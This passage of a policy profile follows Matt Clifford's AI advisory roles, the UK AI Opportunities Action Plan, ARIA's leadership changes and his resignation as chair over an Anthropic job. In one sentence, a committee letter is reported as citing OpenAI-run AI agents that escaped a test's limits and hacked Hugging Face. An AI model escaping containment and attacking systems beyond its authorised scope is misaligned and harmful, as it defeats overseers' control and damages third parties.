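Clifford made his best-known remarks about AI in a TalkTV interview on 5 June 2023, while he was advising on the Taskforce. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), he said people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch large cyberattacks. He said the models he expected in two years' time could make such threats deadly enough to "kill many humans – not all humans". He discussed the arrival of an intelligence greater than our own as a separate danger, and thought two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" for that. Asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said, "I think it is not zero." He wanted global regulation. He also said that AI might cure diseases and make the economy more productive.

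Newspapers ran headlines about AI killing many people within two years. The IET, the British engineering institution, reported that Clifford said these did not reflect his views. He wrote on Twitter that the risks were real and urgent but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". Verdict, which quoted the tweet, had reported his "not zero" as "zero".

Clifford's complaint was reasonable, because he had described what future models might make possible, not forecast an attack. But he became more cautious in his claims about existing models. In November he told MPs that the risk from them was relatively low, and that it was an open question whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish. He did not expect AI to match people across all domains in the next year or two, though he said very intelligent people in the field thought it possible within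 the decade.

In May 2024 Clifford announced an EF programme for founders working on "defensive acceleration", or def/acc. This means speeding up technologies that protect people from major threats, including vaccines, pandemic detection and computer security. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) credited essays by Vitalik Buterin and Michael Nielsen. He wrote that a society facing a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. For AI, he wanted companies that would help governments resist more powerful cyberattacks, or help people agree on what is real when false information is everywhere.

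Clifford ran the London programme himself. EF offered each company it chose $125,000 for an 8% stake and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an adviser. Clifford called defensive technology "close to a free lunch", which is too strong. His first example was missile defence, and an enemy can respond to better defences by building more missiles. The argument works better for vaccines and disease detection because they threaten nobody.

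### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of Labour winning the general election in July 2024, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, commissioned Clifford to write a plan for AI. The government published his 50 recommendations as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. In its three parts, Clifford wanted Britain to invest in computing, data, skills and regulation, to spread the use of AI through public services and business, and to become "an AI maker, not an AI taker" by having leading companies of its own.

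He justified the expense as an "asymmetric bet". He argued that if AI progress slows, Britain will still benefit from today's systems and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, a country with no stake in advanced AI will have the future of its science and work decided by others. This is a good reason to invest something, but it doesn't show how much to invest, and it assumes that money spent on too many data centres would be a small loss.

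Clifford's largest numerical target was for the AI Research Resource, the public supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use. He wanted its capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030, and noted that the cost would rise much less because hardware keeps improving. He also proposed, borrowing an idea from ARIA, that programme directors with "significant autonomy" give large amounts of computing time to a few important projects, because he thought spreading it thinly would achieve little.

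Private companies would build most of the computing capacity. To attract them, Clifford proposed AI growth zones, where data centres would get planning approval and electricity faster. He suggested former industrial towns, coastal Scotland and Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, as sites. He recommended that the planned National Data Library identify at least five valuable public datasets for AI researchers. He also proposed a copyright-cleared collection of British media, from bodies such as the BBC and the British Library, that Britain could license abroad.

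Officials would look for uses of AI in public services, test them cheaply and expand the ones that worked, adding heavier controls only as contracts grew. The last recommendation was to create a unit that would work with private companies to maximise Britain's stake in the most advanced AI.

### What the government accepted and delivered

Ministers agreed to 47 of the recommendations and partly agreed to two, one on the media collection and the other on using the immigration system to attract AI graduates. They answered the recommendation on copyright only by pointing to a consultation. Some of the agreement was tentative. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) says officials would "explore" how to take forward six recommendations on data.

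By January 2026 the UK government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) welcomed the use of AI on a third of NHS chest X-rays, but found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The government was still working with regulators on "sandboxes", schemes that let companies try out products under supervision.

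Ministers had named five growth zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, north-east England and Lanarkshire, and companies had pledged £68 billion of investment. Public computing capacity had risen from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs, a measure of calculations per second, according to the infographic in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Clifford's recommendations account for only part of this increase, because the government was already about to open the Isambard AI supercomputer in Bristol when it published them. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs.

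The government set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to give Britain a stake in advanced AI companies. Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that training a single leading model might soon cost hundreds of millions or billions. A fund of this size can support promising young companies but cannot pay for a British rival to the largest American developers.

Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, objected to the way the government measured its progress. Li wrote in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that Britain would be leading the world if activity counted as success. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) similarly complained that the money had arrived but the infrastructure might not be keeping up. The criticism is fair for the count of 38 actions, since a published strategy and a working supercomputer each count as one.

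### Copyright, energy and Clifford's investments

Clifford's most disputed recommendation was to make Britain's rules on text and data mining "at least as competitive as the EU". Mining means copying large amounts of material so a computer can find patterns in it, as developers do when they train AI. British law allows it without permission only for non-commercial research, while EU law also lets companies do it unless the copyright owner has opted out. Writers, musicians and film-makers feared that a similar rule in Britain would let AI companies use their work without paying.

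The film director Beeban Kidron attacked the process as well as the policy. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* quotes her warning about what happens "if you only listen to those who stand to benefit from a policy". Ministers replied that they wanted copyright rules to support both AI companies and the creative industries. Clifford's proposed media collection would have offered owners a way to be paid, but would have covered only material they chose to license.

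The growth zones would also need a lot of electricity. The government planned to start with a 100-megawatt data centre at Culham and expand it to 500 megawatts. Running constantly at 500 megawatts, it would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, as much as well over a million British homes. Clifford recommended building where power was already available and speeding up the supply of clean energy. Ministers added an AI Energy Council, which would bring together energy and technology companies and consider small nuclear reactors. No such reactor yet operates in Britain, and the government deferred its detailed response on sustainability to a later computing strategy.

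Kidron's complaint about who was advising ministers applied to Clifford personally. He had stopped running EF in 2023 but was still its chair while he wrote the plan, and EF had invested in AI companies such as PolyAI and Tractable. Cheaper computing, open public data and easier government contracts would help businesses like these. TechRepublic reported that he also discussed the plan with venture capital firms. According to ITPro's summary of a Financial Times report, critics thought an unelected investor had too much influence, while others said his access was no surprise because he was personable and knew how to work with politicians.

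Ministers, not Clifford, decided which recommendations to accept, which is a better defence against the concern about his investments than his charm. They published a reply to every recommendation and put the copyright question out to consultation. But they did not mention his investments in that response, and Clifford still had influence because he wrote the recommendations they were choosing from.

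### Adviser to Starmer, and the case for growth

Keir Starmer appointed Clifford as his AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. Clifford worked with a team from Downing Street and the technology department to carry out the plan, and advised on attracting researchers and founders to Britain, according to Government Technology's *Matt Clifford appointed AI Opportunities Adviser*. In June he announced that he would leave at the end of July to spend more time with his family, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025).

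That October he gave a speech on how to "Make the UK Rich Again", which he says has had well over a million views. The following April he argued for growth at length in the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026). He said that British workers had not had a pay rise for 18 or 19 years, and that output per person would be £15,000 a year higher if the economy had kept growing as it did before the financial crisis. He wanted growth because it would pay for things like health care and safer streets, and he thought AI might be the best way to get it. The presenter, Amol Rajan, said that the government had enacted the Action Plan "in full", which was more than ministers had claimed in January.

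Clifford's statements about AI were more consistent than his job titles suggest, though one critic told the Financial Times it was "puzzling" that he could go from running a safety summit to writing the government's AI strategy. He had talked about productivity in the 2023 interview about weapons, and that November he told MPs that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI". In the Action Plan he asked the government to keep expanding the AI Safety Institute, and argued that British companies would give the country influence over the safety of future systems. He told Rajan that he still worried about AI concentrating wealth and power.

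In June 2023 Clifford called for global regulation of AI, but a year later he was promoting defensive technology as an alternative. By 2025 he wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI innovation. He still wanted the state to test the most powerful models, but none of his 50 recommendations would have made those tests compulsory. Ministers went further in their response, promising to consult on a law covering the critical risks from such models.

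## How both men left ARIA, 2025 to 2026

Around June 2025, Gur announced that he would step down as chief executive. According to Chemistry World's *Aria seeks new chief as Ilan Gur steps down*, he had led the agency for three years, a year longer than the initial term Kwarteng had given him. The Act would have let him serve up to ten years. ARIA said it had planned "time-limited leadership from the start" to stay dynamic, and had reached a natural turning point.

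Gur had defended short terms for Programme Directors too, but that does not explain why he left after three years in particular. Times Higher Education reported that he was returning to America.

### Kathleen Fisher takes over

ARIA received 314 applications to succeed Gur as chief executive, and on 19 November 2025 it announced the appointment of Kathleen Fisher, an American computer scientist. Ministers had chosen Gur, but Clifford was responsible for this appointment. He praised Fisher's "proven leadership at the highest levels of government R&D" (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*). Her appointment put a former DARPA leader in charge of the agency, as ministers had wanted when they picked Highnam in 2022.

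Fisher had become known at DARPA for the HACMS programme, which used mathematical proof to protect the software in military vehicles. In a 2014 test, expert hackers tried and failed to take control of a Boeing helicopter while two test pilots flew it. ARIA noted in its announcement that experts had once called the programme impossible, and that some of the largest technology companies now use its methods. Safeguarded AI relies on the same family of methods.

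Fisher later spent three years running DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had more than 50 programmes, over 20 programme managers and a budget of $500 million. ARIA had launched nine programmes by the time it hired her. Lewin reported that she was then leading a cybersecurity initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, while Times Higher Education described her as chair of computer science at Tufts University.

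Because of Fisher's background, Times Higher Education asked whether ARIA would move towards defence research, as ministers wanted the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to do. ARIA said its mission "stays the same". It has since funded security projects under Safeguarded AI that suit her expertise, but they are about software in everyday use, so they are weak evidence of a move towards defence.

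Gur remained in charge until Fisher was fully in post in February 2026. She had promised to concentrate on turning scientific advances into practical benefits for Britain, and she called the note on her first 100 days "Bridging the valley of death", a term for the gap between a laboratory result and a product that someone will pay for. Little is on record about what Gur has done since. A profile of him on the website of Imperial Global USA, Imperial College London's operation in the San Francisco Bay Area, covers his career only up to and including ARIA.

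### Clifford's job at Anthropic

Clifford stayed on as chair. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to work for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), gave this date in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

Anthropic was expanding its work with governments that summer. On 4 August it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, Reuters). The Stack put the policy and global affairs team at 70 people. Clifford would report to Cuéllar as managing director of international affairs, leading the company's dealings with governments outside North America. The job was full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of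 interest concerns*.

Clifford already knew Anthropic, which had joined the voluntary agreement on model testing at his 2023 summit and whose co-founder Jack Clark had advised his EF programme on defensive technology. When Clifford announced the job on 2 September, he wrote that no single actor should decide how AI affects the world. He said people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how their societies build and use AI, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

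Clifford had written a national plan to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) called his explanation hollow and argued that British start-ups would now have to compete for government contracts against a lobbyist with the phone number of every politician and official who matters. But Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, the trade body for such companies, was pleased and joked that Anthropic was becoming the "most British-coded major lab".

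### The safeguards agreed in August

Clifford planned to keep the ARIA chair. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), a new department that had taken over responsibility for ARIA, considered whether it could reduce the actual and perceived conflicts of interest enough for him to stay. Officials followed the general code of conduct for board members of public bodies. McDonald did not mention the reserve power in the ARIA Act that lets ministers make conflict rules for ARIA's board.

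In August, officials agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and other measures were to prevent anyone from using information he obtained as chair to the company's advantage. His original four-year term ended in the middle of that month, which would have been an easy time for him to leave, but McDonald's letter did not discuss that option.

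ARIA was also an Anthropic customer. The technology news site Sifted reported that ARIA held a commercial licence with the company, as it did with other AI providers, according to a summary in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford had taken no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and had no access to them. ARIA's executives used outside lawyers and handled the discussions behind an "ethical wall", which keeps information from a person with a conflict of interest.

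ARIA said the department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust" safeguards. Anthropic added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided what the agency bought and how it spent money on programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Anthropic's account matches what Clifford told the Lords in 2024, before the job came up.

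### Was recusal enough?

The licence alone need not have forced Clifford to choose between the jobs, because a chair can fairly easily stay out of a software purchase. His influence over the people who negotiated it was harder to remove. He had recently appointed ARIA's chief executive, and even if an ethical wall hid the negotiations from him, the negotiators would still answer to a board led by an Anthropic executive.

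ARIA also funds a lot of AI research. By 2026 its programmes covered cheaper AI hardware, ways to prove software is secure, and AI systems that carry out experiments. A decision to expand or drop one of these programmes could affect Anthropic's business even if nobody at the meeting mentioned the company. Recusal works best when conflicts are occasional and easy to recognise, but Clifford's could have come up in much of the board's work on AI.

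openDemocracy concentrated on what Clifford might learn. A chair of ARIA can see confidential information about the value and activities of British companies, and Anthropic had been buying small firms, among them the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. Withdrawing from a vote does not make a person forget what was in the board papers. The August safeguards did cover misuse of information, but a breach of that kind would be very difficult for the department to detect.

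Some critics were more concerned about Clifford's years in government than about ARIA. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, had told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government can make it harder for the state to argue for caution later. This would have applied to Clifford even if he had given up the chair on 2 September, because he had advised Starmer until July 2025 and now represented a developer to governments, potentially including the British one.

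The Next Web reported that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper and that no evidence suggested he had. The dispute was over whether the department should have allowed a situation in which the public had to trust that he had acted properly.

### The resignation

Onwurah called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), begins with an incident in July, when AI agents run by OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Clifford had helped arrange such commitments in 2023.

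She then asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made before letting Clifford remain chair, and what would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident. Finally, she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, five days after making the Anthropic job public. He said he did not want the new role to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). He agreed to stay until 6 November because Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked for time to find a replacement.

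The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out, according to The Next Web. Clifford replied on X that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be accurate, since Onwurah had objected in public without demanding his resignation. But he had intended to do both jobs until MPs complained, and nothing about the Anthropic role had changed in those five days, so the criticism is by far the most likely reason he changed his mind.

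Onwurah said Clifford was right to resign but that "important questions remain". Beeban Kidron, who had attacked Clifford's influence over copyright policy the year before, also welcomed the resignation. She told the Guardian that rebuilding trust required clearly separating the interests of technology companies from those of citizens. The newspaper grouped his case with those of Rishi Sunak, who had taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and George Osborne, the former chancellor, who worked for OpenAI.

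The Business and Trade Committee then took up the matter too. On 7 September its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, sent Reynolds six questions and asked for answers within four days. He asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job and whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). He also asked the government to publish its assessments and advice, and whether it would review the rules on moving from senior policy roles to large technology companies. Byrne complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

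### Stricter rules for the last two months

McDonald answered Onwurah on 18 September, the deadline she had set. He defended the August assessment and listed further safeguards for Clifford's remaining weeks as chair.

The new, broader recusal rule required Clifford to withdraw from any discussion or decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. This largely answered the objection that ARIA's ordinary work on AI could affect the company. Because the rule covered only disproportionate benefits, he could still take part in decisions that would help all AI developers about equally.

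The department also barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic while he remained chair. McDonald did not mention the existing licence. The ban removed the most obvious opportunity for favouritism, but it also meant ARIA had to avoid new work with a leading AI company because of its chair's other job.

Clifford was not to use his position, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. If the company took a public position that might conflict with his duties at ARIA, he had to raise the matter as early as possible. Because these rules relied heavily on his own judgement, the department also required ARIA to report every fortnight on any use of the safeguards, and Fisher to make sure that the whole board understood them.

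McDonald called the result "a comprehensive framework" for a short transition. He did not explain why a two-month period needed tighter rules than the open-ended arrangement officials had approved in August. The department may have been responding to MPs' concerns, but the added rules make it harder to argue that the original ones were sufficient.

Clifford held both jobs into the autumn. In mid-October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the country's government on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Clifford's new job included relations with governments in that region, and he had about three weeks left as chair of ARIA.

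### The search for a successor and the review

BIST was to start arranging the appointment of a new chair during the transition. McDonald did not name a candidate, or an interim chair to take over if the search lasted beyond 6 November. The next chair will have Clifford's power to choose ARIA's chief executive when Fisher leaves.

McDonald also asked his officials to work with the Cabinet Office and other public bodies to find ways to strengthen how the new department handles conflicts of interest. He set no deadline for the review. A year earlier, Kit Malthouse had raised a similar problem, that Programme Directors might leave to join organisations they had funded.

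McDonald outlined the August assessment to Onwurah but did not offer to publish it, although Byrne had asked for it to be published. He left the questions about OpenAI and AI safety for Narayan to answer separately. He did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. The only limit he placed on what Clifford could do for Anthropic after leaving ARIA was the duty to keep sensitive government information confidential.
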